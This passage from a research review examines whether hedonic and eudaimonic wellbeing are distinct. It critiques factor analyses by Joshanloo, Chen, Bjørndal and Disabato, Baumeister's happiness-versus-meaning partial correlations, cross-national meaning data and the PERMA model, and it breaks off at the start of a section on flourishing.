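| Positive relations | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Autonomy | 0.19 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Purpose in life | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Personal growth | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Social contribution | −0.18 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Social integration | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Social coherence | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Social acceptance | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.57 |
| Social actualization | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

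Environmental mastery is more closely tied to the hedonic factor than to the psychological one. Self-acceptance is tied about equally to both, although Disabato and colleagues write that it belongs more with the hedonic side. Social contribution, one of Keyes's five components, loads mainly on the psychological factor. Joshanloo's psychological wellbeing is therefore mostly growth, purpose and the belief that one has something to contribute, and his figure of 0.60 describes how closely this combination is related to feeling good. Adding up Ryff's six scales in the usual way gives a different score, which includes a good deal of hedonic wellbeing.

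Joshanloo's explanation is that mastery and self-acceptance items themselves have emotional content. In one self-acceptance item, for instance, people say whether they feel "confident and positive" about themselves. He adds that these feelings come from particular achievements, such as coping with one's responsibilities, whereas a mood scale records feelings from any source. This is a fair defence of keeping the items in a eudaimonic questionnaire, but it also means that a high score on them partly reflects feeling good.

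A second difficulty is that the data alone don't determine the correlation between ESEM factors. In the invented example, a different pair of factors reproduces every correlation exactly. This pair keeps H but defines the second factor as whatever self-acceptance measures. Self-acceptance then loads at 0.78 on the new factor and at zero on H, purpose loads at 1.09 on the new factor and −0.56 on H, and the factors correlate at 0.83 instead of 0.5. The software chooses among such solutions by a rule that favours simple patterns, with few large cross-loadings. The rule is sensible and would select the original solution here, but the simpler pattern isn't necessarily the true one.

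Joshanloo's published correlations allow a cruder check that avoids this choice. Applying the formula from the example to all six of Ryff's scales and the three hedonic ones gives about 0.80, close to his CFA estimate. Leaving out mastery and self-acceptance, the two scales with the largest hedonic loadings, lowers it to 0.73. Also leaving out life satisfaction, in case it is partly eudaimonic, gives 0.71. Restoring life satisfaction and keeping only growth and purpose as eudaimonic scales gives 0.68. So overlapping scales inflate the correlation in MIDUS, but by about 0.1 rather than the 0.2 that the ESEM result suggests. Feeling good and having purpose and growth still share roughly half their variation.

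### Models with a general factor

If the two kinds of wellbeing share half their variation, a bifactor model can represent the shared half and the separate halves at once. Every item loads on a general factor and on one narrower factor, and the narrower factors are uncorrelated with the general one and with each other. Suppose two purpose items each load at 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on a purpose factor, and a cheerfulness item loads at 0.6 on the general factor. The purpose items correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61, but with the cheerfulness item at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A score on the purpose factor shows how much purpose a person has compared with others who have the same general wellbeing. The tired hospice director from the start of this report would score high on it.

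Chen, Jing and colleagues (2012), in *Two Concepts or Two Approaches?*, used this model to test whether hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing are distinct or are one construct studied by two traditions. If they are distinct, their components should form strong narrower factors that predict other variables; if they are one construct, the general factor should account for most of what the components measure. The first sample was 795 students at the University of Delaware, who answered a 54-item version of Ryff's scales along with measures of mood and life satisfaction. The second was nationally representative.

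Both samples had a strong general factor. All three components of SWB also kept a narrower factor of their own, but only four of Ryff's six did. The general factor accounted for what the items in the other two had in common. These narrower factors also helped predict outside measures, including optimism, depressive symptoms and personality. Chen and colleagues concluded that both claims have merit, depending on whether one looks at wellbeing as a whole or at its components.

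This is weaker evidence for the hedonic–eudaimonic distinction than it may appear. The narrower factors each represented a single component, such as life satisfaction, and the model didn't allow them to correlate. It therefore couldn't represent anything that Ryff's dimensions share with one another but not with SWB, which is what a separate eudaimonic wellbeing would be. Some of the extra prediction may also be trivial. The outside measures included relationship quality and social support, and a factor for positive relations would predict those simply because the items are similar.

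In *The structure of well-being*, Bjørndal, Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for factors in 37 items from several questionnaires, answered by 17,417 Norwegian adults, without assuming a model in advance. Statistical criteria allowed six to ten factors, and they chose six as the easiest to interpret. All six loaded on one general factor: life satisfaction at 0.89, well-functioning at 0.83, positive activation (being interested and absorbed in what one does) at 0.82, social relationships at 0.75, absence of negative affect at 0.72 and autonomy at 0.67. The same structure fitted well in a second sample of 2,125 people, and a similar one fitted in a third sample of 1,987 twins.

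No factor corresponded to hedonic or eudaimonic wellbeing. The item about whether one's activities are worthwhile, which most psychologists would call eudaimonic, loaded at 0.47 on life satisfaction and 0.40 on positive activation. Bjørndal and colleagues infer that models with separate hedonic and eudaimonic components may misdescribe the structure of wellbeing.

Their choice of items limits this inference. Personal growth was the scale furthest from the hedonic factor in Joshanloo's analysis, but the Norwegian survey had no growth scale and only scattered items about purpose, so a split between growth and pleasure could hardly have appeared. The six factors also follow the source questionnaires. All five items from the Satisfaction With Life Scale loaded on one factor, all five from a scale of mastery on another, and all seven from a British wellbeing scale on a third, though one of the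 seven loaded equally on life satisfaction. Each questionnaire had its own wording and answer format, so the six factors may partly reflect these differences. The general factor is harder to explain this way, because it connects items with different formats.

In 2025, Disabato and colleagues proposed a framework that arranges such findings in four levels. The top level is general wellbeing, or "h" for happiness, by analogy with the "g" of intelligence research. They define it as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life". The second level has three "lenses": subjective, psychological and social wellbeing. Each lens divides into two content areas, which form the third level. Subjective wellbeing, for example, contains affect and appraisal. The fourth level consists of specific characteristics such as positive affect or purpose. Researchers choose the level that suits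 their question, and no level is more correct than the others.

Disabato and colleagues also leave out Ryff's autonomy, because resisting convention may be good mainly in Western cultures. They omit social acceptance, coherence and actualization from Keyes's model, which are beliefs about society rather than facts about a person's own life. These three scales load most strongly on the social factor in Joshanloo's table, so the social wellbeing that remains in their framework is quite different from the factor he found.

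The evidence for the four levels is uneven. A single factor fitted reasonably well in five of the six samples that Disabato and colleagues list, but its fit was only 0.88 in the sixth, a European community sample. In an analysis of 14 characteristics among 7,521 people, the general factor explained most of the overlap between them, and the remaining correlations averaged only 0.04 to 0.08. The level of lenses is more doubtful because the correlations between lenses are sometimes close to 1. In *Measuring well-being*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) found the highest correlation, 0.98, between SWB and Martin Seligman's five-part PERMA model. Nobody has yet tested the six content areas by factor analysis. Disabato and colleagues also stress that most of the samples come from rich Western countries, so the framework may not hold elsewhere.

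### What could the general factor be?

A general factor summarises correlations, and several quite different processes could produce the same correlations. Which process is responsible matters in practice. If a programme gives people a stronger sense of purpose, for example, it may or may not also make them more cheerful, depending on why purpose and cheerfulness are correlated.

The general factor may reflect how people answer questionnaires. Some people describe themselves favourably whatever the topic, and someone in a good mood may give higher ratings of purpose, friendships and satisfaction alike. If so, a real gain in purpose need not bring any gain in cheerfulness. All the studies above relied on self-reports, so none shows how much of the general factor would remain if, for example, friends or relatives supplied some of the ratings. Response style seems unlikely to explain the whole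 factor, since it would have to affect answers in much the same way across very different formats.

Hedonic and eudaimonic scores may also correlate because they share causes. Chronic pain, for example, can lower a person's mood and make daily life harder to manage. Temperament probably matters even more. Disabato and colleagues point out that frequent positive affect is central to extraversion and frequent negative affect to neuroticism. Both traits could easily affect how people see their relationships and prospects. If shared causes were the whole explanation, a programme that raised purpose without changing health or temperament would not affect cheerfulness.

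Purpose and cheerfulness might also cause each other. In laboratory studies that Disabato and colleagues cite, people found more meaning in life when they felt good. Purpose could plausibly make people more cheerful too, because progress towards something worthwhile is usually pleasant. Even fairly weak effects could produce the observed correlation without any underlying property called wellbeing. If purpose and cheerfulness start out unrelated and equally variable, and a one-point rise in either raises the other by 0.3 points, the two will eventually correlate at (2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. This is close to the top of the range that Disabato and colleagues give for positive affect and meaning in life (0.38 to 0.54). In this case, the programme would make people more cheerful, though by less than it raised their sense of purpose.

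The same ambiguity exists within subjective wellbeing (SWB). *Toward a Resolution of the Tripartite Structure of Subjective Well-Being* (Busseri, 2015) compares four ways of modelling life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect, including as separate components, as expressions of one higher construct and as a causal system. A one-time survey is poorly suited to choosing between the last two models, since both imply that the three variables will be correlated.

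Finally, the general factor might be a single real property, such as a broadly positive orientation towards oneself and one's life, which purpose, satisfaction and good mood all express. A programme that strengthened this orientation would raise all three. Bjørndal and colleagues mention this interpretation but warn that their factors are statistical constructs and that no adequate theory explains the general factor.

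Twin data from Bjørndal and colleagues count somewhat against the idea that wellbeing is a single property. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that differ between people, so researchers can estimate genetic influence from how much more alike identical twins are. Bjørndal and colleagues put the heritability of the general factor at 40% and that of its components at 26% to 36%. They also compared a model in which all the genetic and environmental influences that components share pass through a single wellbeing factor with one in which those influences can reach each component directly. The model with direct routes scored much better (by 184 points) on an index that penalises complexity, although the single-factor model also fitted acceptably by another measure. If purpose, mood and satisfaction all expressed one property, the direct routes should have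 added little.

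## Do happiness and meaning go with different lives?

Two measures can be highly correlated and still have different causes. If hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing correlate at 0.84 and a personality trait correlates at 0.45 with eudaimonic wellbeing, the trait's correlation with hedonic wellbeing could be anything from −0.11 to 0.86. Events can also change one measure without affecting the correlation. If a rail strike reduced everyone's pleasure by the same amount, average purpose might stay the same, and the people with the most purpose would still tend to have the most pleasure. Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing people, activities and nations.

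### People who score high on one and low on the other

Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff (2002), in *Optimizing Well-Being*, looked for people whose subjective wellbeing (SWB) and psychological wellbeing (PWB) diverged among 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74 in the first MIDUS survey. The latent correlation between the two was 0.84, but the total scores correlated at only 0.59, partly because the PWB score came from the unreliable 18-item version. They split each score into thirds. About 45% of people were in different thirds on the two measures, 23% with higher PWB and 22% with higher SWB.

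That figure includes people who were just above a cut-off on one measure and just below it on the other. Marked divergence was much rarer. In total, about 7% of the sample were in opposite thirds, with 127 people in the top third for SWB and the bottom third for PWB, and 91 the other way round. Two normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.59 would also put about 7% of people in opposite thirds, so these groups aren't evidence of special types of people. Random error probably put some of the 7% there. Correcting the 0.59 for the reliability of the two totals (0.91 and 0.81) raises it to about 0.69, which implies about 5% in opposite thirds. The latent correlation of 0.84, which also leaves out whatever is specific to single scales, implies about 1%. Lives like those of the contented retiree and the tired hospice director therefore seem to exist but to be uncommon.

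The two small groups differed most in age. People with high SWB and low PWB were 55 on average, and people with low SWB and high PWB were 43. The second group was also better educated and more open to experience, describing themselves as more creative, curious and adventurous. When Keyes and colleagues compared everyone with higher PWB to everyone with higher SWB, the same three differences appeared, and the higher-PWB group was slightly more neurotic and more conscientious. Sex, race, marital status and agreeableness made no clear difference. Together, these characteristics explained only about 12% of the variation in which group a person belonged to.

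Keyes and colleagues suggest that older people with less education may be content but have fewer opportunities to grow, while striving makes ambitious young adults somewhat less content. A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. The short purpose scale also gives older people lower scores for having fewer plans, which would by itself produce some of the age difference.

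### Which differences reappear with other questionnaires?

Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, started from philosophical theories and chose or wrote a questionnaire for each. They measured hedonic wellbeing, life satisfaction and desire fulfilment. For desire fulfilment, they asked people to name the six most important things they wanted in life and rate the extent to which they had each. Their eudaimonia scale covers goods that philosophers tend to admire, such as realising one's creative or intellectual potential. The fifth scale, called Rich and Sexy Well-Being, covers wealth, beauty, sex and social status.

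A total of 1,213 people in three online samples, mostly from Britain and the United States, completed the scales. After correction for measurement error, the correlations among the five types ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. The table shows how each type correlated with hedonic wellbeing and with four characteristics of the respondents.

| Type of wellbeing | Hedonic wellbeing | Age | Education | Openness | Negative emotionality |
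|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | – | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.79 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.45 |

Openness again distinguishes eudaimonic from hedonic wellbeing, and by a wide margin. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since one scale has an item on creative potential and the other has one on creative imagination. But openness also correlated at 0.36 with Ryff's 18 items, none of which is about creativity, so the contrast is probably real. Education shows the same pattern as in MIDUS, though weakly. The age difference did not reappear, but this was a poor test because the average age in the three samples was only 32 to 36.

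Other contrasts depend on the choice of eudaimonic scale. Negative emotionality (a tendency to anxiety, low mood and volatility) correlated at −0.47 with the eudaimonia scale but at −0.71 with Ryff's total, which is close to its correlation with hedonic wellbeing. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.72 with the eudaimonia scale and at 0.85 with Ryff's total. Researchers who use Ryff's total will therefore tend to find smaller differences between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing.

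Margolis and colleagues also measured people's tendency to describe themselves in a flattering way. This tendency correlated at 0.49 with hedonic wellbeing and 0.48 with eudaimonia, so it could account for part of the overlap between them. However, happy people may have more good things to report.

### Happiness with meaning held constant

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, drew much sharper contrasts. They surveyed 397 adults three times over a month. Three items measured happiness (such as "In general I consider myself happy") and three parallel items measured meaningfulness, with participants free to interpret both words as they liked. The two scores correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another. The researchers then correlated happiness with many other answers while controlling for meaningfulness, and vice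 versa.

Baumeister and colleagues (2013) concluded that happiness comes from satisfying one's needs and wants and from living in the present. They also concluded that meaning comes from giving to others, expressing oneself and connecting past, present and future, and that it brings stress and worry. They described people whose lives are happy but meaningless as carefree and rather selfish, taking more than they give.

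These conclusions depend heavily on the statistical control. A *partial correlation* measures how A and B are related among people with the same level of C:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

In the survey, trying to help people in need correlated at 0.24 with meaning and 0.11 with happiness. With meaning held constant, the correlation between helping and happiness becomes (0.11 − 0.24 × 0.63) / 0.75, or about −0.05 (the published figure is −0.06). So helpers were slightly happier than other people, but no happier than people whose lives were equally meaningful. Baumeister and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose that helping makes people happier by giving their lives meaning. If they are right, holding meaning constant removes the gain in happiness that would interest a prospective volunteer.

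Of the answers in the table below, they give the ordinary correlations only for helping. The others can be estimated by reversing the formula, using 0.63 as the correlation between happiness and meaning. For helping, this method gives 0.11 and 0.25, almost exactly the published values.

| | Happiness, meaning held constant | Meaning, happiness held constant | Happiness, no control | Meaning, no control |
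|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Negative events | −0.38 | 0.18 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Worrying | −0.24 | 0.11 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Good health | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Able to buy what one needs | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Being a giver | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Helping people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Without the control, most of the opposite associations disappear. Baumeister and colleagues write that people with very meaningful lives have more stress than others, but the table's estimate is somewhat less stress. They also write that healthy and sick people can have equally meaningful lives, yet healthier respondents probably reported more meaning. Stress, health and money are still more closely related to happiness, and giving is more closely related to meaning.

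Holding happiness constant can even create an association between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose stress and meaning are uncorrelated, and happiness correlates at −0.4 with stress and 0.6 with meaning. The partial correlation between stress and meaning is then 0.24 / 0.73, or about 0.33. This happens because a very stressed person who is as happy as a relaxed one must have something that makes up for the stress, and that will often be meaning.

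The claim that takers are happier is weaker still, because the partial correlation between being a taker and happiness was only 0.06 and not significant. Baumeister and colleagues also report givers' lower happiness inconsistently, as significant in their table but not significant in their text. Some of the results are hard to fit into any theory. Feeling that watching television or snoozing "reflects me" correlated with reporting a more meaningful life about as strongly as feeling the same about planning or waiting on others. The researchers ran many correlations, left out a few that made little sense to them, and described the results as tentative until replicated. The British Psychological Society adds that the findings may apply only to North America.

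As a partial check on the result about money, Margolis and colleagues found that personal income correlated at 0.16 with hedonic wellbeing and 0.12 with eudaimonia. Baumeister and colleagues would expect a difference in this direction, but it is far too small to support the idea that money matters for happiness and not for meaning.

### Pleasant hours and worthwhile hours

Happiness and meaning are easier to tell apart by comparing activities than by comparing people. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, asked 625 members of a German online panel to divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. They calculated a pleasure score by subtracting the average rating of four bad feelings, such as frustration, from the average rating of two good ones (happy and relaxed). Their reward score combined how focused, engaged and competent people felt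 with how far they judged the activity to be worthwhile, useful to other people and helpful for reaching important goals.

Work and housework were less pleasant than average but more rewarding, while watching television and eating were more pleasant but less rewarding. Socialising and prayer scored high on both measures, and commuting scored low on both. Time with children was in the middle for pleasure, but among the more common activities only work was significantly more rewarding than it. An earlier version of the method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 2004, measured only feelings and so made time with children look poorly spent. Baumeister and colleagues similarly found that parents who spent more time on childcare reported more meaning but were no happier, after the usual controls. Results from two quite different methods therefore indicate that looking after children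 contributes more to a sense of worth than to pleasure.

White and Dolan found that the type of activity explained 23% of the variation in how rewarding an episode felt but only 7% of the variation in how pleasurable it felt. Across episodes, pleasure and reward correlated at 0.16, compared with 0.63 or more between people's overall ratings of happiness and meaning. The two can diverge by the hour without diverging over a life partly because most people do several kinds of things. Someone who works by day and watches television in the evening gets some of both.

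The reward questions made some of this contrast inevitable, since work is bound to score higher than television on usefulness to others. White and Dolan recognise that people may call an unpleasant hour rewarding to justify having spent it that way. A hedonist could also reply that rewarding activities are those that bring pleasure later, which a study of single days can't test. Still, reward explained 7% of the variation in how satisfied people were with an episode, on top of the 39% explained by pleasure alone.

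### Rich and poor nations

Happiness and meaning differ most sharply in comparisons between countries. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) analysed Gallup World Poll data from 132 nations. Life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich nations, but meaning was higher in poor ones. The question about meaning was "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" (quoted in Today). According to *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of the evidence, nations' average levels of meaning and satisfaction correlated at −0.33, even though individuals who find more meaning in life tend to be more satisfied.

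The two correlations can have opposite signs because nations differ in ways that people within a nation don't. The review compares this pattern to religion. Religious people are typically happier than non-religious people, but the most religious countries are on average less happy, perhaps because people turn to religion where life is hard. Religion may also explain much of the result for meaning. Oishi and Diener found that poor nations' greater religiosity partly accounted for their greater sense of meaning, even after they controlled for education, fertility and individualism. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) makes a related argument about individuals: people with little money depend more on meaning for their happiness, because friendship and faith cost less than the pleasures money can buy.

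The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* goes further and claims that countries lose their sense of meaning as they become richer. A comparison of different countries can't establish that, because it doesn't follow any country over time. The Gallup question also allowed only a yes or no answer, so the poll couldn't distinguish a strong sense of purpose from a weak one among the overwhelming majority of people in poor nations who said yes.

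For years, there was little to check the finding against. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, which criticises psychologists' focus on happiness, says that Oishi and Diener's study was the only one its authors knew of that had compared meaning across many countries. The Global Flourishing Study has since provided a partial replication. It surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and used a different question from Oishi and Diener's, asking people to rate their agreement with "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10 (*Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*). According to Providence's *Largest Longitudinal Study of Human Flourishing Ever Shows Religion's Importance* (2025), meaning was again generally lower in countries with a higher GDP per person, while people in rich Western countries rated their lives more highly overall. But Indonesia, which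 is far from rich, scored highest of the 22 countries on life satisfaction as well as on meaning and purpose.

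## Does PERMA measure anything new?

PERMA is the best-known attempt to put both kinds of wellbeing on one list. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed it in 2011, and the letters stand for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Much of the list was not new. Positive emotion is the same as hedonic wellbeing, since Seligman includes happiness and life satisfaction in it, and Ryff's model already covered meaning and relationships as purpose in life and positive relations. Engagement means absorption in an activity, and accomplishment means success and mastery.

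### How Seligman arrived at five elements

In his 2002 book *Authentic Happiness*, Seligman divided happiness into positive emotion, engagement and meaning. He measured happiness by life satisfaction, which all three contributed to and which he wanted psychologists to increase. In 2005, he writes in *Flourish*, a student, Senia Maymin, objected that the theory left out success, which people pursue for its own sake.

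He came to see two other faults in it. The word "happiness" suggests a cheerful mood, and neither engagement nor meaning is a mood. He also thought that life satisfaction mostly reflects mood, claiming that people's mood when they answer determines more than 70% of the life satisfaction they report. This is hard to reconcile with the two-month retest correlation of 0.82 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale. A passing mood would differ between the two occasions, so it could account for at most about 18% of the variation in scores on that scale.

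In the new theory, wellbeing resembles the weather. No single reading defines the weather, but temperature, humidity and wind speed all contribute to it. Seligman set three conditions for counting something as an element of wellbeing:

- It contributes to wellbeing.
- Many people pursue it for its own sake, and not merely to get one of the other elements.
- Researchers can define and measure it independently of the other elements.

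Seligman bases his argument for accomplishment on tournament bridge, where some experts play only to win. Losing devastates them however well they played, some of them cheat, and many say they feel nothing when they win. He infers that they pursue winning for its own sake, not for pleasure or absorption.

Seligman had more trouble justifying relationships as an element of wellbeing. Every good relationship he knew of also brought pleasure, engagement, meaning or accomplishment, and he couldn't think of an experiment to show that people would want relationships without these benefits. He included them anyway, arguing that large human brains evolved to solve social problems and that cooperative groups outcompeted others. But evolution could have drawn people together by making company pleasant, in which case they might pursue relationships for the pleasure.

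The first condition is circular as it stands. If wellbeing consists only of the elements, researchers cannot measure it separately to check whether an element contributes to it.

Seligman also held in 2011 that some elements are partly objective. A student may find an all-night conversation profound and realise years later that it was nonsense. Abraham Lincoln may have despaired of a life that others judge full of meaning. Seligman therefore rejected the economist Richard Layard's view that happiness is the best measure of wellbeing, and wanted governments to track subjective and objective measures of all five elements.

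### The PERMA-Profiler

The usual PERMA questionnaire covers only the subjective side. *The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) reduced more than 700 items to 15, three for each element. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and each element's score is the average of its three items. Eight further questions cover negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness. The total score is the average of the 15 main items and the happiness question.

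Suppose a woman scores 8 on every element except relationships, where she scores 3, and rates her happiness at 7. Her total is (12 × 8 + 3 × 3 + 7) / 16, or 7.0, almost exactly the average among the 31,966 people who took the final version. Butler and Kern therefore advise users to report all five scores instead of condensing them into one, but some studies, such as *Self-esteem as a mediator between perfectionism and mental health outcomes*, use only the total.

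The five scores vary in quality. In the combined samples, alpha was 0.90 for meaning but 0.72 for engagement, and the engagement items poorly capture what Seligman meant. He described engagement as "different, even opposite, from positive emotion", because people who are fully absorbed usually report feeling nothing. Yet the latent correlation between engagement and positive emotion was 0.88, probably because the item about feeling "excited and interested in things" loaded at 0.86 on the engagement factor, while the item about losing track of time loaded at only 0.46. Meaning and accomplishment were even more strongly correlated, at 0.91. Relationships correlated less strongly with accomplishment (0.64) and engagement (0.65).

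### The comparison with subjective wellbeing

Goodman and colleagues recruited 517 American adults online and gave them the 15 main items. To measure subjective wellbeing (SWB), they used the Satisfaction With Life Scale, one question about happiness and three about negative emotion. A confirmatory factor analysis with one factor for the three SWB scores and another for the five PERMA scores gave a latent correlation of 0.98 between them.

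Positive emotion belongs to both models, so some overlap was inevitable. When Goodman and colleagues moved positive emotion to the SWB factor, the correlation fell only to 0.94, and when they left out both positive emotion and the happiness question, it was 0.95. As in Longo and colleagues' second sample, a shared answer format may also have inflated the correlation. All the items used the same five-point scale, and the questions about happiness and negative emotion came from the PERMA-Profiler.

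Exploratory structural equation modeling (ESEM), which allows cross-loadings, produced two factors that correlated at 0.85 and matched neither model. Life satisfaction, happiness, positive emotion, low negative emotion and relationships loaded on one factor, and engagement, meaning and accomplishment loaded on the other. The happiness question had an impossible loading above 1, often a sign of a badly specified model. Removing the question fixed this, and the factors then correlated at 0.86. Two factors also fitted better than one (0.99 against 0.96 on an index where 0.95 is very good). So there is some evidence of a split in these data, but relationships fall on the side of feeling good, and the two factors share about 72% of their variation.

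Goodman and colleagues then correlated both CFA factors with 24 character strengths, such as curiosity and bravery. The two factors' correlations differed by 0.02 on average. The largest difference was for self-regulation, which correlated at 0.08 with SWB and 0.15 with PERMA. The researchers also used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. It produced three groups, which were low, medium and high on everything, so no group combined high meaning with low satisfaction, for example.

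These results make a separate PERMA total hard to justify, but they provide much less evidence about the five elements. A latent correlation compares what the five PERMA scores have in common with what the three SWB scores have in common, and leaves out anything specific to one score. Engagement correlated at only 0.38 with life satisfaction, or about 0.52 after correction for measurement error. Goodman and colleagues accept that the components differ, but argue that Seligman gave no good reason for grouping these five together.

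### Seligman's reply

Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, accepted the data but not the conclusion. He said he had never offered PERMA as a new kind of wellbeing, only as a list of wellbeing's elements. In his baseball analogy, fans rate pitchers overall and also rate their fastball, curveball and knuckleball, and the combined pitch ratings correlate at 0.98 with the overall rating. A coach who concluded that the three pitch ratings were redundant could only tell his players to pitch well. Similarly, Seligman argued, a therapist who knew only about SWB could only tell clients to be more satisfied.

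The analogy is a good answer to the charge of redundancy. A total can be perfectly predictable from its parts and still be useless for deciding which part to work on. But Seligman is wrong to claim that the 0.98 correlation "strongly confirms" that the elements contribute to wellbeing, because a good mood that led people to rate everything favourably would produce the same correlation. Seligman suspects that such a halo effect inflated the correlations among the elements. Many other lists of things that happy people report would probably have correlated with wellbeing as strongly.

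He also conceded more than he needed to. The 0.98 correlation convinced him that SWB is probably the "final common path" of the elements, and he wrote that it confirmed Layard's theory. He had rejected that theory in 2011 because people can be wrong about their relationships or achievements. A study that uses only self-reports can't test this objection, because someone who wrongly believes that both are going well will score high on PERMA and on SWB.

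The concession repairs the circular first condition, since researchers can now ask whether an element raises SWB. But it turns PERMA into a theory of what produces SWB. It also creates a problem for positive emotion, because in 2011 that element included life satisfaction, which would now be both a cause and an outcome.

Seligman's reply sets out six criteria, including that the list of elements should be short and exhaustive and should suggest specific interventions. He grants that PERMA isn't exhaustive and names health, vitality and responsibility as other candidates. Health meets the original three conditions at least as well as some of the five elements do. Many people value it for its own sake, it plausibly contributes to wellbeing, and Butler and Kern's health score correlated at only 0.32 to 0.48 with the five elements, which correlated at 0.46 to 0.78 with one another. Only the preference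 for a short list excludes health, and that preference can't determine which five elements to keep. Goodman and colleagues cite a review that counted 196 components across 99 questionnaires, which allows about 2.3 billion different sets of five.

### What would show that the separate scores are useful?

The elements would be worth measuring separately if one of them were a better predictor of something than the total is. Butler and Kern's correlations allow a rough check.

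| | Sample | Positive emotion | Engagement | Relationships | Meaning | Accomplishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1,974 | −0.61 | −0.38 | −0.49 | −0.55 | −0.49 | −0.61 |
| Loneliness | 31,331 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.46 |
| Self-efficacy | 1,905 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Burnout | 195 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.57 | −0.56 |
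| Work performance (self-rated) | 293 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Compassion for others | 264 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Identifying as an activist | 285 | 0.01 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The elements clearly have different correlates, but in most rows the total predicts about as well as the best single element. Where one element predicts better, the reason is sometimes trivial, as when feeling loved predicts not feeling lonely. In the most interesting exception, people who found their lives meaningful were somewhat more likely to call themselves activists, while people who felt joyful were not, and the total barely reflects this difference. The gap between 0.20 and 0.01 is larger than expected by chance with 285 people, but it comes from a single survey.

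A therapist would use the scores differently, to find a client's weak spot, which requires the gaps between scores to be reliable. Subtracting one score from another removes what they share but keeps the random error in both. Relationships scores have a variance of 4.62, of which about 18% (0.83) is error, and accomplishment scores have a variance of 3.17, of which about 21% (0.67) is error. The gap between them has a variance of about 3.66, and the two error variances add up to 1.50, or about 41% of it. For the gap between meaning and accomplishment, the figure is about 61%. The five-point gap in the example above is far too large to be random error, but a gap of a point or two could easily be.

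Recent validation studies mostly don't test whether PERMA measures anything new. *PERMA Well-Being Model and Profiler* modelled the five scores of 2,927 Saudi adults as indicators of a single factor, which provides evidence about the total score rather than the separate elements. *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* (Jourdan, Serrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about the factor structure. Researchers in Turkey and Italy found support for five factors, but in Australia neither a five-factor nor a one-factor model fitted satisfactorily. Jourdan and colleagues tested a French translation on 612 adults and examined whether the scores predicted flourishing, anxiety and depression. They adjusted for age, gender and education but not for SWB, so even strong predictions would not show that the elements add anything to SWB.

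Seligman himself suggested better tests: ratings by spouses and colleagues, studies that follow people over time, and interventions aimed at single elements. These tests have produced little evidence so far. Goodman and colleagues knew of only one study that had used other people's reports, and it found no separate types of wellbeing. In his reply, Seligman recommends exercises that he says build the elements, such as writing and delivering a letter of gratitude. But according to *Flourish*, his centre's early trials of such exercises measured only life satisfaction and depression, so they can't show that an exercise builds meaning or relationships in particular.

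To test the pitching analogy directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a programme that targets either their lowest PERMA element or one chosen at random. If SWB rose more in the first group, the coach would have learned something from the separate scores that could not be learned from the total.

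## Is flourishing more than the absence of mental illness?

Keyes combined hedonic and eudaimonic scales to diagnose mental health, a different purpose from Seligman's. Psychiatrists could diagnose only mental illness, so in practice anyone without a disorder counted as healthy. *The Mental Health Continuum* (Keyes, 2002) proposed classifying people who feel good about their lives and function well as *flourishing*, people who do neither as *languishing*, and everyone else as having moderate mental health.

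He also claimed that mental health and mental illness are two dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. They correlate negatively, so people with a disorder are less likely to flourish, but every combination is possible. A man with panic disorder may love his work and have close friends, and a woman with no disorder may find her life empty. Psychologists call this the dual-continua model.

Flourishing would be more than the absence of mental illness even if both lay on a single dimension, just as being tall is more than not being short. The controversy is over whether wellbeing and mental illness are separate dimensions. A single dimension cannot account for people who have a disorder but are doing better than some people without one, so the case for two dimensions depends on whether more than a few such people exist.

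### The rule for flourishing

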